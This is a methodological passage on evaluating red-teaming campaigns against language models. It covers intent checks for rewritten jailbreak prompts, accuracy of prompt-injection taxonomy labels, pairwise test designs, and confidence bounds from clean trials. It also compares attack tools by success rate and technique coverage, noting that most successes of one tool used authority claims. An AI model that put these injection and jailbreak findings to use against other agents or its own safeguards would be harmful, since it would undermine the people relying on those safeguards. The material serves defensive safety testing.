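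A program can check whether the request survived a reversible transformation by decoding the prompt and comparing the result with the original. A free rewrite can't be decoded this way, so a reader has to judge it. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) has a language model rate each rewritten prompt from 1 to 5 for similarity to the original request. A score of 2 means the prompt is on a related topic but has lost the intent, 3 means it keeps part of the intent, and 4 means it keeps all of the intent but expresses it indirectly. A tester could accept only prompts that score 4 or higher.

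*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) uses a small model trained on about 7,000 examples to make a yes-or-no decision. The instructions are to work out what the prompt is trying to obtain, then check whether that includes the original request. The main nouns and actions must be present, but synonyms and changes to the background are acceptable. This is a good test for vague rewrites, but if applied strictly, it would reject an encoded prompt unless the tester decoded it first. Automatic checkers make mistakes, so a person should read a sample of the accepted and rejected prompts.

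### How accurate the labels are

Chang and colleagues combine fixed rules with a model judge. Ordinary code checks whether an attack comes in several parts and whether it needs decoding. The judge handles questions that depend on meaning, using written definitions, examples and decision rules. Its instructions are to treat the attack as evidence and never obey it. If a case lacks the information needed for a label, the system marks it as insufficient.

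They ran this system with four OpenAI models on 1,049 instances and compared the results with human labels, leaving out the question of whether the system trusts the source. All four matched the human labels on the two questions that code answers, as expected, since the code was the same each time. The three newer models generally did better than GPT-5.4-mini on whether an attack is on topic and whether it disrupts the user's task. Price was a poor guide to accuracy, since GPT-5.6-Luna labelled the whole set for $0.91 and was about as accurate as GPT-5.6-Terra, which cost $7.46.

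One of Luna's mistakes shows why it is hard to decide whether an attack is on topic. The user had asked an agent to pay a bill, and the injection contained an instruction to make a different transfer that would reveal which music service the user subscribed to. Luna labelled the attack on topic because both actions were payments, but the human label was off topic because the payments had different purposes. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. 949 of the instances come from AgentDojo, which pairs a smaller set of user tasks with a smaller set of attack goals, so the same misunderstanding can recur many times.

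The same system checked whether newly generated attacks had three requested properties. It accepted 35 of 40 on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts. These figures depend on the labeller being right, because an attack it misread could pass.

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a language model assigned about 95% of the attack groups to the taxonomy. Experts reviewed 200 of these classifications and judged 92.0% correct (95% confidence interval: 87.4% to 95.0%). In 12 of the 16 errors, the model chose the right broad category but the wrong attack type within it.

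Two experts also labelled 115 samples separately. The researchers report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70 for the 507 attack types (leaves) and 0.84 for the 24 grid cells. One expert accepted 92% of the model's classifications and the other 72%. When they disagreed, it was usually because the stricter expert wanted a more specific type. The 92.0% accuracy therefore depends partly on how specific a label has to be.

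Damianakis and Psounis try to reduce such disagreements in PIAtlas by applying their tests in a fixed order. The labelling model decodes any hidden text first, because the other tests need readable text, and checks for a plain instruction last, because every injection contains one. It must also quote the words that justify each label. One of the researchers labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched closely, but this researcher had helped design the taxonomy, and outsiders might read the definitions differently.

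In AutoPI's procedure, three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each text after the run, with no information about which tool wrote it or which technique that tool requested. A label normally counts if at least two calls agree. All three had to agree for Claude Haiku 5.5, a robust target against which each attacker succeeded only four to six times. On a calibration set, a single call labeled sub-techniques with 89% precision and 87% recall.

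In all these studies, agreement falls as the units get finer:

| Comparison | Broad units | Finer units | Finest units |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, two experts | – | 86% (cells) | 70% (attack types) |
| *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, two models | 95% (attacker's aims) | 81% (cells) | 63% (attack types) |
| PIAtlas, model and researcher (F1) | 0.97 (classes) | 0.92 (techniques) | – |
| AutoPI, three calls to one model (overlap) | 0.96 (classes) | 0.90 (techniques) | 0.84 (sub-techniques) |

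F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that were found. The measure differs from row to row, so figures are comparable only within a row.

Some texts get no label. The model provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of AutoPI's labelling calls, and the researchers excluded texts that had fewer than two sets of labels. The exclusion removed about 10% of one competing tool's successes on the main benchmark but hardly any from most other runs. Missing labels can therefore make one campaign's coverage look lower than another's.

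### How a few wrong labels inflate coverage

An error rate of a few percent sounds harmless, but coverage is unusually sensitive to it, because one wrong label is enough to mark a rule. Suppose a campaign has 500 successes that all belong to 10 of 34 techniques. Each success gets one label, and 3% of the labels are wrong and land at random on the other 24 techniques. The 15 wrong labels then falsely mark

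$$24\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{23}{24}\right)^{15}\right) \approx 11.3$$

techniques on average. Coverage reads about 63% when the true figure is 29%. The attack success rate doesn't change at all, because the labels affect only where the successes are counted.

Testers can require more evidence before they count a technique. If the real successes are spread fairly evenly, each of the ten real techniques has nearly 50 and easily passes any of these requirements:

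| Requirement for counting a technique | Techniques falsely marked (average) | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| At least one label | 11.3 | 63% |
| At least two labels | 3.1 | 38% |
| At least three labels | 0.5 | 31% |
| Two labellers agree, with independent mistakes | under 0.1 | 29% |
| Two labellers agree, but share a third of their mistakes | 4.6 | 43% |

A minimum count is the easiest remedy, but it also removes techniques that did work, but only once or twice. In a campaign with only five successes, it could remove nearly every technique, so unanimous labelling is a better choice. The minimum also has to rise with the number of successes. With 5,000 successes and the same error rate, each unused technique would receive about six wrong labels, and a minimum of three would exclude almost none of those techniques.

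Double labelling works very well if the labellers make different mistakes. Several calls to the same model with the same instructions probably make many of the same mistakes, as in the last row of the table. A different model or a person gives a more independent second label.

Testers can also estimate the error rate from a random sample that a person has checked, and correct the total. Suppose the campaign appears to cover 21 techniques, and the person finds three wrong labels in a sample of 100. That suggests 15 wrong labels among the 500. If $K$ is the true number of techniques, the tester solves

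$$K + (34-K)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{34-K}\right)^{15}\right] = 21$$

and gets about 10, which is correct. But three errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate of anywhere from about 1% to 8%. At 1% the same calculation gives 16 or 17 techniques, and at 8% wrong labels alone could account for all 21.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across techniques, but labellers tend to confuse similar ones. If all 15 wrong labels fell on four techniques that resemble those actually used, measured coverage would be at most 41%. But each of the four would have about four labels, enough to pass a minimum of three, and a second labeller might well make the same mistakes.

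A person can work more efficiently by reading every success in the techniques that have only a few. In the example, the falsely marked techniques contain 15 successes between them, so reading every success in techniques with fewer than ten would remove nearly all the false marks. The person should also read a sample from the common techniques, because a rare technique's only success may have been mislabelled as one of theirs.

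## Choosing which combinations to test and how often

A red team with a list of rules and a way to label prompts still has to decide which rules to combine and how many prompts to use for each combination. Combinations matter because attackers use them, and most of the jailbreak conversations studied in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) used more than one technique. T-way designs, which cover every combination of a few factors at a time, are one way to keep the number of tests manageable.

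### ASTRAL's grid of harms, styles and persuasion

ASTRAL, a tool from Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), describes each prompt by three factors: one of 14 safety categories (such as privacy violation or financial crime), one of six writing styles (such as slang or role play), and one of five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert). That makes 420 combinations. ASTRAL can pick a smaller set that covers every pair of values from different factors, but Ugarte and colleagues tested all 420 combinations with three prompts each, for a total of 1,260 prompts.

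GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts, working from examples of each category, style and technique. In one version, it also searched recent news for material. The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Mistral, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3. GPT-3.5 also judged the responses. On 706 responses that people had checked, it flagged 90% of the unsafe ones and 2.4% of the safe ones.

The two best versions of the ASTRAL generator drew 1,126 and 1,121 unsafe responses from the seven models, about 13% of responses in each case. As a baseline, Ugarte and colleagues sampled 1,260 prompts from a public dataset, 90 per safety category. On five of the seven models, at least two of the three ASTRAL versions found more than twice as many failures as the baseline. This difference is hard to attribute to the grid, because the generator was also given 20 prompts per category that had already worked on GPT-3.5.

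Role play was the most effective style on most models, followed by technical terms, though neither worked well on the two Llama models. The safety category also mattered, but the persuasion technique made hardly any difference. Ugarte and colleagues report these results one factor at a time, so they do not show whether any combination was more effective than you would expect from its factors separately.

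A pairwise design would have been much smaller. The three factors have 184 pairs of values, and 84 combinations are enough to cover them all. At three prompts per combination, the design would need 252 prompts.

Three prompts give very little information about a single combination, especially on a robust model. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes how testers used ASTRAL on o3-mini before its release, and *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports unsafe-response rates of 1.19% for o3-mini and 11.98% for DeepSeek-R1. At 1.19%, 1,260 prompts produce about 15 failures, so most of the 420 combinations have none. The o3-mini failures were too few to compare styles or categories.

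### Pairs that nine benchmarks miss

Chang and colleagues used pairwise coverage to audit existing tests, not to design new ones. They labelled the attacks in nine prompt-injection benchmarks with their nine two-way questions. There are 36 ways to pick two questions and four ways to answer each pair, which gives 144 pairs of properties. A pair of properties is covered if at least one attack in any of the benchmarks has both.

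The nine benchmarks together miss 19 of the 144 pairs (13.2%). Most of the missing pairs combine two rarer properties, such as an instruction being invisible to the user, applying only under some condition, or changing the agent's memory. The benchmarks miss 15 of the 36 such pairs (41.7%).

Researchers usually build a specialised benchmark to test one unusual property and keep everything else ordinary. StepJack, for example, splits its attacks across several inputs, and Trojan Hippo plants instructions that stay inactive until a later request. Each property therefore appears somewhere in the collection of benchmarks, but two unusual ones seldom appear in the same attack. More samples do not fix this. LLMail-Inject, for instance, contains 208,095 distinct attacks, but they all belong to four scenarios, which determine the attacker's goal.

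Six well-chosen attack configurations can fill the gaps by covering all 144 pairs. Most of the effort would go into building the test system, which would need a persistent memory, several input channels and both trusted and untrusted sources.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether new combinations expose new failures. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo and rewrote each so that the injected instruction was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of the agent's actions. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 originals but failed on 17.5% of the variants. When they added four defences in turn, its failure rate on the variants ranged from 2.5% to 20%.

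This is useful evidence that a clean result on one set of attacks may not carry over to another. But the researchers chose this model partly because it had resisted every original case, so almost any new set would have looked harder. Every variant also had all three properties, so the results cannot show whether one property, a pair or all three together were responsible.

### How many factors a failure needs

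Covering pairs of factors makes most sense if few failures need three or more. The main evidence for software is *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data-management system. A single condition triggered 67% of the failures, and one or two conditions triggered 93%. The 93% that Goldstein and colleagues attribute to two-way interactions therefore includes the single-condition failures, and only about a quarter of the failures needed exactly two conditions.

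Results for other software were similar. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws. No failure in any of the systems that Kuhn and colleagues reviewed needed more than six conditions. They limit this conclusion to inputs with a small set of distinct values, and to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events. A conversation with a language model fits neither description well. Even for ordinary software, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors.

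Another difference is that a software bug usually appears whenever its conditions are met, whereas an attack technique makes a language model more or less likely to fail. Suppose plain requests succeed 2% of the time, a technique raises this to 10%, and a delivery mode raises it to 6%. If the two effects add up, the combination should succeed 14% of the time. A measured rate of 14% is higher than the rate for either part alone, but it is not evidence of an interaction, and testers could have predicted it without running the combination.

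*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) studies bias rather than jailbreaks, using 13 open models' answers to questionnaires about 10,000 invented people with varying identities. Audits often report an interaction whenever a combination of two identities fares worse than each identity alone. On artificial data with no interactions, this rule wrongly flagged 66 of 738 combinations on average, while a test against the sum of the separate effects flagged fewer than one. On the models' real answers, only 3.0% of combinations differed detectably from that sum.

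Interactions may be more common in attacks, where the effect of a technique or delivery mode can depend on the harm area. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses for every harm category except sexual content, where the rate fell from 20.3% to 17.7%. *AJAR* (2026) describes a similar pattern when the target has access to tools, with some harmful behaviours becoming easier to elicit and others harder.

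There is also some evidence of interactions among three factors. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) estimates that the combined effect of two attack components was 35 percentage points larger than the sum of their separate effects, but 9 points smaller than that sum when a third component was present. Both estimates are very uncertain because they depend on how the researchers treat ambiguous responses.

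*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and Koliousis, 2026) tested image and text classifiers on altered inputs. If three alterations act independently and a model is correct 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under each one alone, it should be correct 50.4% of the time when all three are present ($0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7$). Real alterations are not always independent, so the paper's tool learns from tests with one or two alterations and predicts the results for three or four. Its error in average robustness was below 7%, and it needed 60 to 80% fewer runs. This suggests that tests of small combinations can predict average performance fairly well, but an error of several percent is too large for a red team looking for a 1% weakness.

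A low average failure rate can also hide failures on many questions. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four models questions about pictures and altered the picture, the wording or both. On the questions that two Qwen models had answered correctly under all 40 single alterations, the models failed fewer than 0.6% of the tests that combined alterations. But they failed at least one of the 400 combinations on 26 to 29% of those questions.

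Wan and Wang also tried pairwise designs with four factors: the type and strength of the alteration to the picture, and the type and strength of the alteration to the wording. With 25 tests, these designs found 53 to 57% of the affected questions, while starting with the strongest alterations found 65 to 68%. Many failures required a particular combination of all four factors, which a pairwise design can miss because it only guarantees coverage of combinations of two. These failures were wrong answers about pictures, not safety failures, but a red team that splits a technique into several small factors could have the same problem.

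Kuhn and colleagues counted how many factors each software failure needed, but none of this work does the same for jailbreaks. Pairwise coverage is a reasonable minimum for a campaign, and keeping some of the budget for larger combinations makes sense.

### A design with 96 rows

Suppose a red team has 12 techniques, 8 harm areas and 3 delivery modes: a message from the user (U), a retrieved document (D) and the output of a tool (T). The full grid has $12 \times 8 \times 3 = 288$ combinations. The number of pairs is

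$$12 \times 8 + 12 \times 3 + 8 \times 3 = 96 + 36 + 24 = 156$$

Each row of a design specifies one technique, one harm area and one delivery mode. A row contains only one pair of technique and harm area, and there are 96 such pairs, so no design with fewer than 96 rows can cover everything. To reach exactly 96, the testers give each of these pairs one row and rotate the delivery modes:

| Technique | Harm 1 | Harm 2 | Harm 3 | Harm 4 | Harm 5 | Harm 6 | Harm 7 | Harm 8 |
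|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | U | D | T | U | D | T | U | D |
| 2, 5, 8, 11 | D | T | U | D | T | U | D | T |
| 3, 6, 9, 12 | T | U | D | T | U | D | T | U |

Each row tests one technique with each delivery mode in two or three harm areas. Each column tests one harm area with each delivery mode using four techniques. The design therefore covers all 156 pairs but only a third of the full combinations (96 of 288).

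With 30 trials per row, the campaign takes 2,880 runs, compared with 8,640 for the full grid. The reduction is modest because two of the factors have many values, but it grows as testers add factors with fewer values. For example, adding a choice of three languages would triple the full grid to 864 combinations, while the 96 rows could still cover every pair of values.

This design leaves some results ambiguous. If the first technique often succeeds in the first harm area, the testers cannot tell whether it does so generally or only when the user sends the message directly. To find out, they can test the same technique and harm area with the other two delivery modes, which takes 60 more trials.

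If the second technique does not work in tool output, the testers should switch the rows that combine the two to another delivery mode and remove that pair from the denominator, which leaves 155 pairs. They should not delete the rows, because each is the only one that combines the technique with a particular harm area.

### Why one trial is not a test

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that responses flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness, and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. Running each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt, and at least ten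 for decisions about deployment.

Ten runs help to classify a single prompt, but they are not enough to find a rare weakness. If a row fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ trials is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a weakness appears in 1% of trials, a team that runs 30 trials has a 26% chance of seeing it at least once and will miss it about three times out of four.

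The same formula shows how much a clean result rules out. The 95% upper bound $U$ is the failure rate at which $n$ clean trials would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \qquad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 clean trials, $U$ is 9.5%, so a row that fails one time in eleven could still produce this result. For the three prompts in each ASTRAL combination, $U$ is 63%.

The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives almost the same answer once there are 30 or more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the requirement for a 1% harm rate as 299 clean prompts. Testing each of the 96 rows that many times would take 28,704 runs.

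Pooling rows is much cheaper. Each technique appears in eight rows, so it receives 240 trials in total:

| What the testers pool | Trials | Chance of seeing a 1% weakness | 95% upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| One technique in one delivery mode | 60 or 90 | 45% or 60% | 4.9% or 3.3% |
| One harm area in one delivery mode | 120 | 70% | 2.5% |
| One technique | 240 | 91% | 1.2% |

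The 1.2% bound applies only to the mix of harm areas and delivery modes in the design. Suppose a technique makes the model fail 8% of the time in one harm area and never in the other seven. The average failure rate is 1%, which is consistent with the bound, but an attacker who cares only about that harm area will succeed 8% of the time. A report should give the bound for each row as well as the pooled one.

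These bounds also hold only if every trial is valid and the judge catches every failure. If six of the 30 prompts no longer contain the harmful request, the remaining 24 give a bound of 11.7%. If the judge misses a tenth of the unsafe responses, as ASTRAL's did, the bound for 30 valid trials rises from 9.5% to about 10.6%.

Testers have to fix the number of trials in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same formula to detectors of AI-written text, warns that deciding when to stop based on the results requires a different calculation. It also reports that a bound below 0.1% requires 2,995 clean trials.

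A clean result is stronger evidence of safety if the attack would probably have broken a weaker model. Kaur compares a risky model that a campaign breaks 90% of the time with a safe one that it breaks 10% of the time. The campaign is nine times as likely to fail against the safe model. Matching the evidence from one such failure would take about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark, if those prompts elicited harm from the risky model once in 1,000 attempts and from the safe one half as often. If a campaign breaks both models 90% of the time, its failure doesn't help distinguish them. Testers can check for this by running some rows against a model with known weaknesses. If those prompts fail there too, the target's 30 refusals are very weak evidence that it is safe.

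### Many rules at once

With 96 rows, a few will look good by luck. Suppose every row fails 10% of the time. Each has about a 4% chance of producing 30 clean trials, so about four of the 96 will look clean. A report that singled out those four and put an upper bound of 9.5% on their failure rates would be wrong about all of them. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that safety testing in other fields has the same problem when engineers monitor many possible faults and most never occur.

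The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of rules. For 96 rows the bound becomes

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{96}\right)^{1/30} \approx 22\%$$

This bound holds for all the rows at once with 95% confidence. To bring it back down to 9.5%, the testers would need 76 trials per row, or 7,296 runs, which is most of what the full grid would need at 30 trials per combination. Pooling helps here too, lowering the corrected bound to 2.3% with 240 trials for each of 12 techniques.

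Comparisons between rules need a correction too. Twelve techniques can be paired in 66 ways, so even if all of them were equally effective, a test with a 5% error rate would produce about three false differences. Holm's method, a common remedy, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/66, the second with 0.05/65 and so on, until one exceeds its threshold. The correction has to include every comparison the testers made, even those they do not report. For nine ranked models, *evalci* (2026) discusses only the eight gaps between neighbours but corrects for all 36 possible comparisons. After this correction, three of the eight gaps are no longer significant.

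The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated trials. If it wrongly flags 2.4% of safe responses, a row with no real failures has a 52% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 trials, so about half the rows of a perfectly safe model would appear broken. Testers should therefore confirm each apparent failure before they count the rule as broken.

### When thirty prompts are nearly the same

The formulas above treat each trial as independent, but near-duplicate prompts tend to succeed or fail together.

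Survey statisticians have a correction for this. If trials come in groups of $m$ similar prompts and the outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a generator fills each of three templates in ten ways. The upper bound after 30 clean trials depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation within a template | Effective trials | Approximate 95% upper bound |
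|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

When a row has no failures, testers can't estimate its correlation from that row alone, because every outcome is the same. They have to estimate it from rows with some failures, or from an earlier campaign with the same generator.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates redundancy from the composition of the attacks instead. It lists the components of each jailbreak and ignores any that appear in every jailbreak. The similarity of two jailbreaks is the number of remaining components they share divided by the number that appear in either. With equal weights, ten jailbreaks that each have a similarity of 0.5 to all the others count as about 1.8. This works well for comparing different combinations of techniques. It is less useful within a row, where every prompt uses the same technique by design, so all 30 could count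 as one even if their wording and requests were quite different.

Repeated runs of the same prompt are the most obvious kind of group. Thirty runs of one prompt measure how often that prompt works, but they provide little evidence about other uses of the technique. For a fixed budget, sending 30 different prompts once each is usually better, with only a few repeated to see how much the target's answers vary.

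Varying the wording alone may not be enough, because other attack settings can also affect success. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tests nine versions of an attack in which one model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's replies. The versions combine three templates with limits of one, two or three rounds. The paper recommends reporting the result for each version, the best result, the average, and the share of requests that the target answered under at least one version. In a pairwise design, testers could make the template and the round limit extra factors, or at least vary both within each row and record them.

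Testers can also remove near-duplicate prompts before sending any to the model, as Samvelyan and colleagues do. They should then replace the discarded prompts so that each row still receives 30 trials. If the generator cannot produce 30 distinct prompts for a rule, testers should report the smaller number of trials and the wider bound for that row.

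## Counting tested and broken rules, and comparing campaigns

After a campaign, testers have a log of how many valid trials each rule received and how many confirmed failures those trials produced. They can summarise it with the share of rules tested, the share of rules broken, and the failure rate within each rule. Researchers use "coverage" for more than one of these measures. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* uses it to describe what benchmarks try, while Damianakis and Psounis count only what succeeds.

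### Three figures from one log

Suppose a list has $K$ feasible rules. Rule $r$ received $n_r$ valid trials, which produced $f_r$ confirmed failures, and the testers require $m$ valid trials before they call a rule tested. Then

$$\text{tested} = \frac{|\{r : n_r \ge m\}|}{K}, \qquad \text{broken} = \frac{|\{r : f_r \ge 1\}|}{K}, \qquad \text{failure rate of } r = \frac{f_r}{n_r}$$

Here is an invented log for five rules, with $m = 30$:

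| Rule | Valid trials | Confirmed failures | Failure rate | Tested | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 200 | 50% | yes | yes |
| B | 60 | 3 | 5% | yes | yes |
| C | 60 | 0 | 0% | yes | no |
| D | 5 | 1 | 20% | no | yes |
| E | 0 | 0 | unknown | no | no |

Both shares are 60%, but they refer to different rules. Rule D counts as broken because one confirmed failure shows that a weakness exists. It doesn't count as tested because five trials are too few to measure the true failure rate, which could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. Neither share distinguishes rule A, which makes the target fail half the time, from rule B, which makes it fail one time in twenty.

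Across the whole log, 204 of 525 attempts succeeded, so the attack success rate (ASR) by attempts is 39%. This is an average of the target's failure rates on the individual rules, weighted by the number of trials per rule. If the testers had given rule A only 60 trials and changed nothing else, the ASR would have been about 18%, although the target would have been no safer.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a campaign of 674 attacks on the model Llama Scout, with an overall ASR of 85%. Persona framings worked every time, and a simple encoding worked 75% of the time. All of these rules are broken, so only their success rates distinguish them. Unaltered requests worked 80% of the time, so the encoding may have made the attack slightly less effective. Testers should include plain requests as a baseline so that they don't credit a technique with failures that would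 have happened without it.

### Better attacker or weaker target

A higher share of tested rules means the campaign tried more of the list. A higher share of broken rules is ambiguous, because it can result from a stronger attacker or a weaker target.

The coverage formula that Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, propose has this problem. For $P$ categories of unsafe content and $L$ languages, they define

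$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{I}\,(x_{p,l} > N)$$

Here $x_{p,l}$ is the number of distinct successful prompts that the attacker finds for category $p$ in language $l$ within a fixed computing budget, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if that number exceeds $N$ and 0 otherwise. In the paper, the budget is 10,000 generated prompts and $N$ is 1,000, so a category counts as covered if more than a tenth of the prompts are distinct successes. The categories are harms, but the formula would work the same way for techniques.

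Hu and colleagues note that higher coverage indicates either a more effective attacker or a less safe target. Their English experiments, which cover 14 categories, show both effects. The experiments use a basic attacker, which is a language model given only a description of the category, and a fine-tuned attacker that has also learned from its earlier successes and failures.

| Attacker | Target | Categories covered | Average ASR |
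|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Llama 3.1 8B | 9 of 14 (64.3%) | 21.1% |
| Basic | Qwen 3 8B | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 22.4% |
| Basic | Mistral 7B | 11 of 14 (78.6%) | 28.4% |
| Fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 of 14 (92.9%) | 56.2% |

Replacing the target changed coverage by at most two categories, while improving the attacker added four. A reader who saw only 64.3% in one report and 92.9% in another could easily conclude that the second model was much less safe, even though both reports tested the same model. The share of categories tested would have been the same in both, because even the basic attacker wrote 20,000 prompts for every category.

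Because the threshold is high, a category in which 9% of the 20,000 prompts succeed counts as uncovered, just like a category that nobody tried, even though it yields 1,800 successful prompts. The threshold also makes coverage behave much like an ASR. When Hu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the fine-tuning data, the average number of distinct topics among the successful prompts rose from 182 to 346 per category, but coverage fell by one category.

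They also measured ASR as the target received safety training against the attackers' prompts. Over two rounds, the basic attacker's ASR fell from 21.1% to 13.7%, and a fine-tuned attacker's fell from 48.4% to 39.4%. A developer who used the basic attacker before the training and the fine-tuned one afterwards would have seen the rate rise from 21.1% to 39.4% and might have concluded that the training had done harm.

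### What an untested class can hide

The share of tested rules matters most for claims about the worst case, because a campaign that omits the class of attack the target resists least will overstate the target's robustness. Suppose a target survives 97%, 95%, 92%, 90%, 88% and 60% of scenarios against six classes of attack. Testers who leave out the last class will report a worst case of 88%, which is 28 points too high. The average changes much less, from 87% with the last class to 92.4% without it, and even the average over all six gives little sign of the weakness.

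Testing another class can lower the reported minimum or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. If two teams test the same model, the more thorough team will therefore tend to report that the model is less robust. They can avoid this by comparing the minimum over the classes that both tested.

How often an attack succeeds in one form can also be a poor predictor of how often it succeeds in another. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which changing the form of a single data leak raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to as much as 100%.

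### High success with few techniques

Few studies measure the variety of successful attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR) but only 11 evaluated diversity.

Damianakis and Psounis measured both in November 2026. They mainly attacked Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on 949 AgentDojo scenarios, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. They also attacked Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 of these scenarios, and Qwen on the 41 scenarios of a second benchmark, IPI Arena. In this study, the ASR is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Coverage is the share of techniques in their taxonomy, PIAtlas, that appear in at least one successful injection, so it measures broken rules.

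The researchers compared their tool, AutoPI, with three other adaptive attackers. Climbing the Hill is a language model trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack, and here it did so on AgentDojo with Qwen itself as the target. AutoDojo uses a language model to improve injections during the attack, but it does not support AgentDojo's largest and hardest set of scenarios.

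One of AutoPI's search strategies repeatedly rewrites the template that comes with AgentDojo. Another, the taxonomy sweep, writes an injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas, then tries up to three variants of each injection that fails. Counting the original template, the sweep makes up to 529 attempts per scenario.

Some attackers need far more computing per attempt than others, so Damianakis and Psounis compared ASRs by allowing each attacker the same amount of computing, including any training. The limit was what the full taxonomy sweep used, about 51 GPU-hours. They took the coverage figures from longer runs, in which Climbing the Hill and PIMiner had 100 attempts per scenario. The extra attempts could only help the competing tools' coverage.

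| Attacker on AgentDojo (target: Qwen) | Attempts per scenario for the ASR | ASR | Techniques with a success (of 34) | Techniques among 98 successes (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 1 | 10.4% | 5 | 5.0 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoDojo | 104 | 62.2% (easier scenarios only) | 21 | 18.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | 601 | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
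| AutoPI, sweep without variants | 133 | 24.4% | 26 | 21.3 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 529 | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |

AutoDojo's run used about three times its share of computing, so its ASR is an upper bound.

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, but with ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the model was obliged to comply. In the full sweep, no technique appeared in more than 72% of successes.

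AutoPI's own strategies can be compared more directly because they use the same software and attacker model. With 529 attempts each, rewriting the template broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, while the full sweep broke 42.9% with 31. By the hundredth attempt, rewriting had found all 20 of its techniques, and the sweep had found 24 of its 31.

### Comparing at equal sample size

A campaign with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique, so its count of broken rules tends to be higher. Its count of combinations also tends to be higher. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a tool that labels each attack with one of nine risk categories and one of twelve strategies, giving 108 combinations. The first 500 successful attacks that started from the agent's internal state covered more than 95 of these, and coverage kept growing as the tool generated more samples.

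Damianakis and Psounis correct for this by drawing random sets of $k$ successes from each attacker and averaging the number of techniques in each set. The average can also be calculated directly. If an attacker has $n$ successes and technique $i$ appears in $n_i$ of them, the expected number of techniques among $k$ successes is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - \binom{n - n_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that none of the $k$ sampled successes uses technique $i$. Climbing the Hill, for example, had 788 labelled successes. A technique that appeared in only one of them has a 98 in 788 chance, about 12%, of appearing in a sample of 98, so rare techniques count for much less than common ones.

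The full sweep's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5 when they are compared at 98 successes each. Much of its lead comes from techniques that worked only a few times, where labelling mistakes matter most.

The order reversed on IPI Arena, where no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes. At eight successes each, PIMiner averaged 16.9 distinct techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI's full sweep 8.8. PIMiner uses about five techniques in each injection, while the sweep's successes averaged 1.6. Eight of the sweep's successes therefore have only about 13 technique labels in total, too few to match PIMiner even if every label were different.

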